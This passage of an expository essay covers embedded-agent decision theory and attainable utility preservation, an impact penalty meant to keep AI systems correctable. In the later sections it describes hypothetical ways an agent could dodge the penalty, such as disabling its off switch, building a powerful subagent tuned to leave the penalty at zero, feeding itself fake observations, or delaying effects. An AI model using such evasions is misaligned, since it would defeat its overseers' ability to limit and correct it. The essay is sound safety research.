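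Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal excludes such cases by assumption. It requires, roughly, that the agent's expected shortfall after any action it might take is not much larger than after the actions it would normally take. The new professor violates this condition, because the shortfall is 0 after declining and 8 after accepting. Proving that the condition holds for particular sets of hypotheses is an open problem, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for mixtures that favour short programs, as AIXI's does. They do not need the condition for agents that look further and further ahead as time passes.

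The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that includes it. Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor construct one using reflective oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They suggest that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. This is an appealing description of Maya, but nobody has tested it on people.

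*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes another repair, in which Self-AIXI sometimes acts at random. With a small amount of this exploration, the agent provably comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour in the long run, without Catt and colleagues' extra assumptions. The new professor would now occasionally accept a review by chance and then write it. After two such reviews, its record would be three out of seven, or 43%. Accepting is better than declining above 40%, so from then on it would accept on purpose.

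Exploration lowers an agent's average utility. If Maya got an offer every year and tossed a coin in one year out of ten to decide whether to reply, she would average 9.7 instead of 10, even with perfect choices in the other years. Random acts can also do permanent damage. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent can destroy itself and still satisfy a guarantee of optimal behaviour, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything. The guarantee is only that the shortfall becomes small, which can happen even if attainable utility ends up low.

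### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues describe the agent and its environment together in a single hypothesis, which they call a universe. A universe assigns a probability to every possible record of actions and observations. The agent averages over many universes to get a prediction $\rho$. This prediction consists of a self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's next action, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next observation after a given action.

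Every quantity that has been called "attainable utility" can be defined in this framework. If the agent runs both parts of $\rho$ forward, it calculates the value it expects, which is the predictive reading. If it keeps the environment model but replaces the self-model with the best possible policy, it calculates the optimal reading. If it chooses only the next action and leaves later actions to the self-model, it calculates a value between the two. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that act on the optimal value and agents that act on the intermediate one.

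If the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge on the truth, even if the world changes over time. If the agent always chooses the policy it considers best, its self-model eventually predicts that it will do so, and the expected shortfall therefore disappears.

The agent here uses a single set of weights for its beliefs about itself and about the world, whereas a Self-AIXI agent keeps them separate. With shared weights, the agent's own action can be evidence about the world. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the copy's choice values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1,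 so it cooperates.

Causal decision theory instead holds the copy's choice fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2p$, so defecting is always better. An agent that is sure its copy will cooperate would then calculate that it can attain 3. But it gets 3 only if it defects while its copy cooperates, which never happens if the two act alike. Whether 2 or 3 is attainable therefore depends on which decision theory defines what the agent "could" do, an ambiguity that does not arise in a Markov decision process.

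Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential answer. They argue that an embedded agent's choice is an event in the universe like any other, and that treating it as an outside intervention discards information. This argument is persuasive for the copies, but the same reasoning implies that the robot never takes the right-hand road. Conditional probabilities alone do not give an agent what it needs to distinguish evidence that matters to its decision from evidence that misleads it.

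### Beliefs that nothing corrects

The framework has to avoid dividing by zero when the agent considers an act it is sure not to take. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require $\rho$ to give every possible record nonzero probability. A single universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

Giving every action a nonzero probability makes the actions' expected utilities defined but not sensible, because an action's value can come entirely from a hypothesis that the agent considers almost certainly false. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is almost certain that it will take the $10 and get $10. It gives one chance in a million to a random universe, in which it might take either bill and each bill pays nothing or $6 with equal probability. If it supposes that it takes the $5, only the random universe is left, so it expects $3. If the bills in the random universe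 paid nothing or $30 instead, it would expect $15.

The agent that expects $15 from the $5 bill takes it, receives $5 and learns that its estimate was wrong. The agent that expects $3 from the $5 bill correctly takes the $10 bill. But it would have made the same calculation if the other bill had been worth $50, and it would never have discovered the mistake because it would never have taken that bill.

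Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that experience never contradicts and under which every agent's policy is the best one available. If Maya never answers letters, she may believe that a reply would ruin her life. She correctly predicts that she will not reply and will keep a job worth 4. Under her beliefs, her optimal value is also 4, so she has no shortfall. An agent with broad beliefs has some incentive to experiment, since information is useful, but not if it expects the experiment to end in disaster.

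The optimal reading has the same weakness if one calculates it from the agent's beliefs, as Turner does. An onlooker who knows that the offer is firm would put this Maya's optimal value at 10. If the company withdrew the offer, the onlooker would say that she had lost an option worth 6 more than her present job, but neither reading of attainable utility, calculated from her beliefs, would change.

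### A predictor that includes its own predictions

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to their framework to get a set of universes that contains the agents reasoning about it. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that averages over programs that can query the predictor itself. An oracle answers these queries, such as whether the predictor assigns a probability greater than 0.7 to the next bit of the record being 1. Because the definition is circular, the main result is a proof that at least one such predictor exists. They do not know whether it is unique for a given set of starting weights.

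Programs that run forever without producing anything add nothing to this predictor's forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their probability to either answer. In return, all agents that use the predictor must start from the same beliefs, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before acting, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan. An agent with a reflective oracle can plan without limit and have its own starting beliefs.

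Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to the language models behind current AI systems, which also use one model to predict both actions and observations and return an answer without an endless regress. The comparison is an analogy rather than a proven result. Their agents update exactly on a whole life's history, and the researchers consider training a neural network to reliably approximate this an open problem.

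### The three requirements compared

Each achievement listed for a theory in this table is a theorem, with two exceptions. Coherence is an axiom in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, and a Cartesian frame is only a description.

| Theory | Consistent self-forecasts | Sensible values for acts not taken | Feasible computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Coherent, but possibly wrong | Any coherent value, and none for an act with probability zero | Depends on the agent's beliefs |
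| Logical induction | In the long run | Not without trials | Computable, but far too slow |
| Cartesian frames | No forecasts | Lists results without probabilities | Easy for small tables |
| Reflective oracles | Yes, sometimes several | Not by themselves | Only in the limit |
| Joint AIXI | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, if it considers its own policy | Only with exploration, in the long run | No |
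| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | Yes, in the long run | Bad values can last forever | No |

Consistent self-forecasts are the best understood of the three. The complacent Maya looked like a paradox, but two quite different theories now give her the same forecast of one half. One is computable in principle, and a program's guesses can converge on the other, but neither would give a real person a usable forecast before Friday.

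Values for acts not taken are a harder problem, because more computing power would not correct them. Of these theories, only exploration guarantees that inaccurate values get corrected, and it needs repeated opportunities. Maya gets her offer only once, so her belief that a reply would get her the job has to rest on other evidence, such as what she knows about employers and what happened to other people who answered in time. None of the theories explains how an agent should apply such knowledge to an act it has never tried and expects not to take.

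## Attainable utility as a penalty on an AI system's actions

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives a robot its reward for a task, minus a penalty for changing how well it could achieve other goals. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) treat design as a game with several rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, watch what the robot does, and correct the function. The designers can correct a robot that goes to the wrong part of a factory, but if it breaks expensive equipment, a better reward function won't repair the damage. The robot should therefore keep the correct goal achievable even before the designers have managed to specify it.

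### The formula

The designer supplies the reward $R$ for the task and a list of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, each of which stands for another goal. The action value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best the robot could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

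$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. The robot therefore divides it by the total it could attain after doing nothing, which has to be positive:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

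The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and his co-authors loosely interpret it as the designer's view of how wrong the task reward might be.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box. The direct route takes one step, but the robot knocks over a vase on the way. The designer has listed three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after the direct step | Size of the change |
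|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase upright | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tidy the shelves | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Reach the charger | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | | 11 |

With $\lambda = 0.67$, the direct step is worth $1 - 0.67 \times 11/24 = 0.69$. A detour takes three steps, each with a scaled penalty of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.996, the detour is worth 0.97, so the robot goes round the vase. If $\lambda$ were below about 0.02, the robot would go straight through the vase to save two steps.

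The robot is also penalised for getting closer to the charger, although nobody objects to that. Penalising gains discourages the robot from disabling its off switch. If the designers are about to shut it down, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch would raise all its action values, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

The penalty has to define attainable utility as the best the robot could do at each goal. If the robot copies the key to every room in the building but plans to use only one, its best possible performance at many goals rises, and the penalty counts that change. If $Q_i$ instead measured how well each goal would fare under the robot's actual plans, copying the keys would change almost nothing, and the robot could gather power with almost no penalty as long as it did not yet intend to use it.

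### The robot's abilities and people's

The penalty measures the robot's attainable utility, although people care about their own. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner explains that people's attainable utility would be complicated to formalise, and that using the agent's own as a proxy gives better behaviour. Daniel Filan questioned this on AXRP, saying that when a robot breaks a vase, the problem seems to be that the vase's owner can no longer display it, not that the robot can't. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason for using the robot's attainable utility, because it is hard to say what actions are open to a person.

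Turner also argued that the proxy might be good enough because people's ability to correct the robot, and the robot's ability to do what they want, limit how far their prospects can fall. This assumes that the robot's ability to achieve a goal is evidence of theirs, which is not always true. His example was that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

The proxy can fail in more serious ways. Suppose a robot locks its owner's workshop and keeps the only key. It can still go in and let her in, so its ability to achieve goals that involve the workshop hardly changes, and the penalty is close to zero. She has lost little if she can order it to open the door, as Turner's argument implies, but if she can't, she has lost the workshop and the penalty doesn't reflect that. People also need things that robots don't, so a robot that pollutes a well incurs almost no penalty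 unless one of its auxiliary goals requires clean water. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options" and contrasts this with its own method, which gives priority to limits on harm to others.

### No free attainable utility

The "no free attainable utility" theorem in Turner's 2018 post is meant to guarantee that an agent cannot avoid the penalty. According to the theorem, if an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own utility function $u$, compared with doing nothing, it also changes the attainable utility of at least one other utility function.

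His proof starts from the fact that the agent controls its own actions. He argues that an action can raise the attainable utility of $u$ only by raising the probability of some observation that $u$ scores highly. Every other utility function that scores this observation highly then becomes more attainable too.

The proof has two gaps. First, the utility functions in the 2018 post score the agent's actions as well as its observations, so $u$ could reward the action itself even if the action doesn't change what the agent will see. Second, the claim doesn't hold for every utility function. Suppose an action raises the chance of a red light from 50% to 90%, and the light is otherwise blue. The expected value of a function that scores red 1 and blue 0 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the expected value of one that scores both colours 1 stays at 1.

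The theorem is still true, for a simpler reason. Halving every score that $u$ gives produces a different utility function, and its attainable utility changes whenever that of $u$ does. But the theorem does not guarantee that the change in the other function is large, or that the function is on the designer's list. Turner's 2018 design used every computable utility function, so $u$ itself was on the list and the penalty followed without any theorem. A robot with thirty auxiliary goals has no such guarantee, and only experiments can show whether thirty are enough.

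### Five small worlds

The 2019 experiments used five grids, in which a robot could move in four directions or stay still for up to 20 steps. Each grid contained one possible side effect. The robot might

- push a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck (Options);
- bump into a person who was pacing up and down (Damage);
- disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps (Correction);
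- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed (Offset);
- stop a pallet that was on its way to a person (Interference).

The robot never observed a penalty for these side effects. Its thirty auxiliary reward functions were random numbers assigned to states, so none of them described a crate or a person. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with several altered versions of it, an ordinary learner, and relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

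| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
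| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

These failures show why the comparison with doing nothing has to start afresh at each step. If the robot compares the world with its starting state, it stops the pallet, because the pallet's movement counts as a change. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it puts the rescued vase back, because in that world the vase breaks. AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If the robot did nothing, the pallet would still move and the rescued vase would stay safe, so the robot has no reason to interfere with either.

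AUP without planning fails the off-switch test because doing nothing does not shut the robot down immediately. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. The planning version corrects this by simulating several further steps of doing nothing after each action.

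Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world. This supports the idea that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, but Turner told Filan that in 2019 he could not explain formally why they should. The worlds are also very simple, and the researchers designed the off-switch test themselves. When someone compared similar tests in Turner's 2018 post to demonstrating AIXI's intelligence by having it learn tic-tac-toe, he replied that the tests at least supported the basic premises.

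### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests and said that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can grow chaotically, and an agent can disturb them just by coming near. A SafeLife world has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids.

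Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been without the agent. Random rewards over so many states would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers collected what the agent saw as it wandered at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could attain this reward, and most of the remaining training on the task with the penalty.

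The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty. AUP used the same algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

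The higher rewards are surprising because the penalty gives the agent something to optimize besides the reward. The creators of SafeLife had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect policies but not necessarily of learned ones, and they suspect the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

The last task is the best evidence for AUP. In the second and third tasks, an agent with a simpler penalty on cells that differ from their starting state caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent, though it earned less reward. Nothing moves by itself in those tasks, so an agent that leaves cells alone will score well. In the last task, where yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

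A single auxiliary goal worked well, but the choice of goal mattered. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly in the others. The results with four and eight auxiliary goals also surprised them, because more goals had meant fewer side effects in the small grids. When they made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

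The main results come from agents tested in the worlds they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. The side-effect score also measures a change in the state of the world, which Turner says is not the same as impact. The score works as a measure of impact here only because the researchers had decided that green cells matter.

### Beliefs and language models

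The grids and SafeLife both let the agent see enough to treat its surroundings as known. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends the penalty to agents that are unsure what state they are in. If $b$ is the agent's probability distribution over states before it acts and $b'$ the distribution afterwards, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] \Big|,$$

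where each auxiliary utility $u^{(i)}$ gives a state a score between 0 and 1. One of them might score 1 if the off switch works and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that the switch works, and would be only 60% sure after drilling through a wall. If its other auxiliary utility, for a working power supply, would not change, the penalty is $(0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15$.

This formula compares expected utilities of states, without a maximum over what the agent could do later. It measures attainable utility only if the designer chooses scores that describe abilities, as the score for the switch does. The formula can also penalise learning. If the robot is 50% sure that the switch works and a person's reply settles the question, its estimate moves by 0.5 either way, although the switch itself has not changed.

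The penalty is one of five parts of the agent's objective. In order of priority, the agent should defer to people, keep the off switch accessible, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. The parts are weighted so that a small gain in a lower one cannot outweigh a failure in a higher one. Nayebi proves a bound on the chance that an agent breaks the safety rules, provided it learns each part accurately enough and plans well enough. The proofs do not show how to learn the five parts. Nayebi says that methods for estimating impact inside a language model work on conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but need richer data before they can cover agents that use tools for hours.

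Optimal action values are rarely available for a language model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces them with scores from other models and adjusts the weight of the penalty after each outcome. It reports fewer harmful actions by language-model agents in coding tasks and text games. Because a score can be any judgement about an action, this tests the form of AUP's penalty more than the idea of attainable utility. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to measuring what such agents could do, but uses the measurement to evaluate them rather than restrain them.

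Most other work on language-model agents deals with side effects without a theory of impact. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests in which one model imitates an agent's tools, to expose risky actions without real consequences. It also describes a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. These methods can stop an agent from deleting a database, but they do not measure how much power the agent gains.

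### Doing nothing

Every version of AUP depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing, but some agents cannot do nothing. Turner described to Filan an agent that moves forward through a branching tree, so that every step closes off some options. Turner suggested that a good default would keep the agent able to pursue whatever goal people later give it. But an agent that judged its actions against a policy of keeping options open would want to take sushi off a conveyor belt before the sushi reached the end, even if no one had asked it to.

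Restarting the comparison at each step also creates a problem, which Filan illustrated with an example from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. A robot opens a door to leave the house, and if it then does nothing, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but the robot would incur a penalty for raising its ability to achieve goals that involve the vase. The robot therefore leaves the door open. A designer wants the robot to undo this kind of effect but not the intended results of its work. Filan said that a robot that cures cancer should not then kill as many people as the disease would have. He suggested treating the wind differently from people's responses, but Turner did not know a clean way to do this.

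For an embedded agent, the value of doing nothing also depends on the agent's prediction about itself. Turner lists among the flaws of the 2018 design that attainable utility preservation (AUP) "leans heavily on counterfactuals". Suppose a robot stands still only when its circuits are damaged. If it uses ordinary conditional probabilities, it judges standing still by what happens to a damaged robot. Let an auxiliary goal be worth 10 to a working robot and 1 to a damaged one. Opening a drawer leaves the value at 10, so the penalty should be zero. But the robot compares 10 with 1 and gets a scaled penalty of 9, which is enough to stop it from opening the drawer. If it then learns that it often stands still while working properly, the penalty disappears and it opens the drawer.

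Nayebi avoids this prediction by defining inaction as an imaginary act that leaves the world unchanged. The agent then compares its beliefs after acting with its present beliefs. The drawback is that changes that would have happened anyway, such as a battery running down, count towards the penalty. Another possibility is to compare acting with handing control to a person, which a robot can actually do. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy along these lines, though its purpose is to judge how well an agent performs, not to measure side effects.

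### Time steps and self-modification

The formula assumes that time comes in steps, and the first question under "Embedded agency" in Turner's list is what happens if it does not. The size of a step affects the penalty. Suppose a robot walks through a doorway, and halfway through, its ability to achieve some goal rises from 5 to 7 before returning to 5. The change is 0 if the walk is one action, but if it is two actions, the penalty counts a change of 2 twice. Turner points out that dividing actions more finely can only increase the total penalty in his 2018 design, so steps that are too small make the agent too cautious. This is still a problem if the penalty is meant to measure impact, because the same walk gets two different values.

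The 2018 design also divides time into long periods, and the agent plans only to the end of the current one. As that end approaches, the penalty covers less of the future. Turner asked whether an agent would wait until late in a period to do something with large long-term effects. He hoped people could discourage this by shutting down any agent that did nothing for a long time and then resumed work.

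Self-modification is hard to analyze because a Markov decision process does not include the agent's program as part of the world. Turner expects AUP to discourage general self-improvement, since a more intelligent agent can achieve nearly every goal better, but he admits that the formalism cannot express this argument. An improvement that helped only with the agent's task, and stopped working whenever the agent pursued anything else, could avoid the penalty. He also thinks that an embedded agent might rewrite itself to try less hard, because thinking uses energy and so has some impact. This could be good or bad, and he did not know how to reason about it.

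### Power in another system

The penalty tracks one agent's abilities, but an agent can also have influence through another system. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has stressed this difficulty, known as the subagent problem. Suppose the box-carrying robot, whose attainable utilities for its three auxiliary goals are 10, 8 and 6, builds a second machine to deliver boxes. If the machine obeys all the robot's orders, the robot can achieve its auxiliary goals better and is penalized. If the machine uses up everything in the building, the robot can achieve them less well and is also penalized. But the robot could design a machine that pursues only box delivery, refuses all other orders, and keeps the robot's three values at exactly 10, 8 and 6. The penalty is then zero however powerful the machine becomes.

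In 2018, Turner argued that creating a powerful successor is about as impactful as being one, since AUP does not depend on who is responsible for a change. This argument applies to the first two machines but not the third, which is designed to leave the robot's abilities unchanged. Measuring people's attainable utility instead would help, because it would fall if a machine took over the building. But people's abilities are so hard to formalise that AUP uses the robot's own as a proxy.

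Nayebi uses a rule for new agents instead of a penalty: any agent the system creates must inherit the same five-part objective. The rule depends on recognising when the system has created an agent, and an attacker could still alter the new agent's objective. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the safety rules, but agents can be checked over a limited number of steps.

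### Doubts about penalising impact

An agent penalised for its impact has a reason to look for ways to avoid the penalty. Turner's 2018 post lists several that people had suggested to him. The agent could build a device that feeds it observations that keep its attainable utilities level, while it pursues its task without restraint. It could delay an effect until after the period that the penalty covers. It could also set events in motion early that will cancel a later penalty. Turner proposed an additional check that penalises any action that does not make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He expected each of these tricks to include at least one such action, but he had no proof.

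The penalty also applies equally to good and bad uses of power, which limits what the method could achieve even if it worked perfectly. A system that needed great influence to stop a dangerous rival would face the same obstacle as the rival. Turner accepts this but thinks a restrained system could still do useful ordinary work, such as making a factory somewhat more efficient.

Someone also has to decide how much impact to allow. Turner proposed starting with a very small allowance and increasing it until the system becomes useful. Abram Demski objected that this invites people to keep increasing it out of greed. Turner agreed, but saw no reliable way to find the right level automatically without building in human values. By 2021, a similar worry, about competition between firms, was one of his main reasons for doubting AUP's more ambitious uses. He still thought AUP could be useful for getting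 a robot to avoid breaking things without being given a list of what not to break.

Turner gave Filan two further reasons for doubting AUP. First, it does not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the objective its designers wrote. Second, he had come to think it was a mistake to design advanced AI to maximise any objective, because almost any objective would lead such a system to a catastrophic outcome. He has since also rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies the goal of the system it trains. In his later view, rewards shape a system's habits during training, but the system need not have reward as its goal. Training with an AUP penalty could then still produce a robot that acts carefully, as it did in SafeLife, but the robot would not necessarily have the goal of keeping its abilities unchanged, and it might not act carefully in situations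 unlike those in training.
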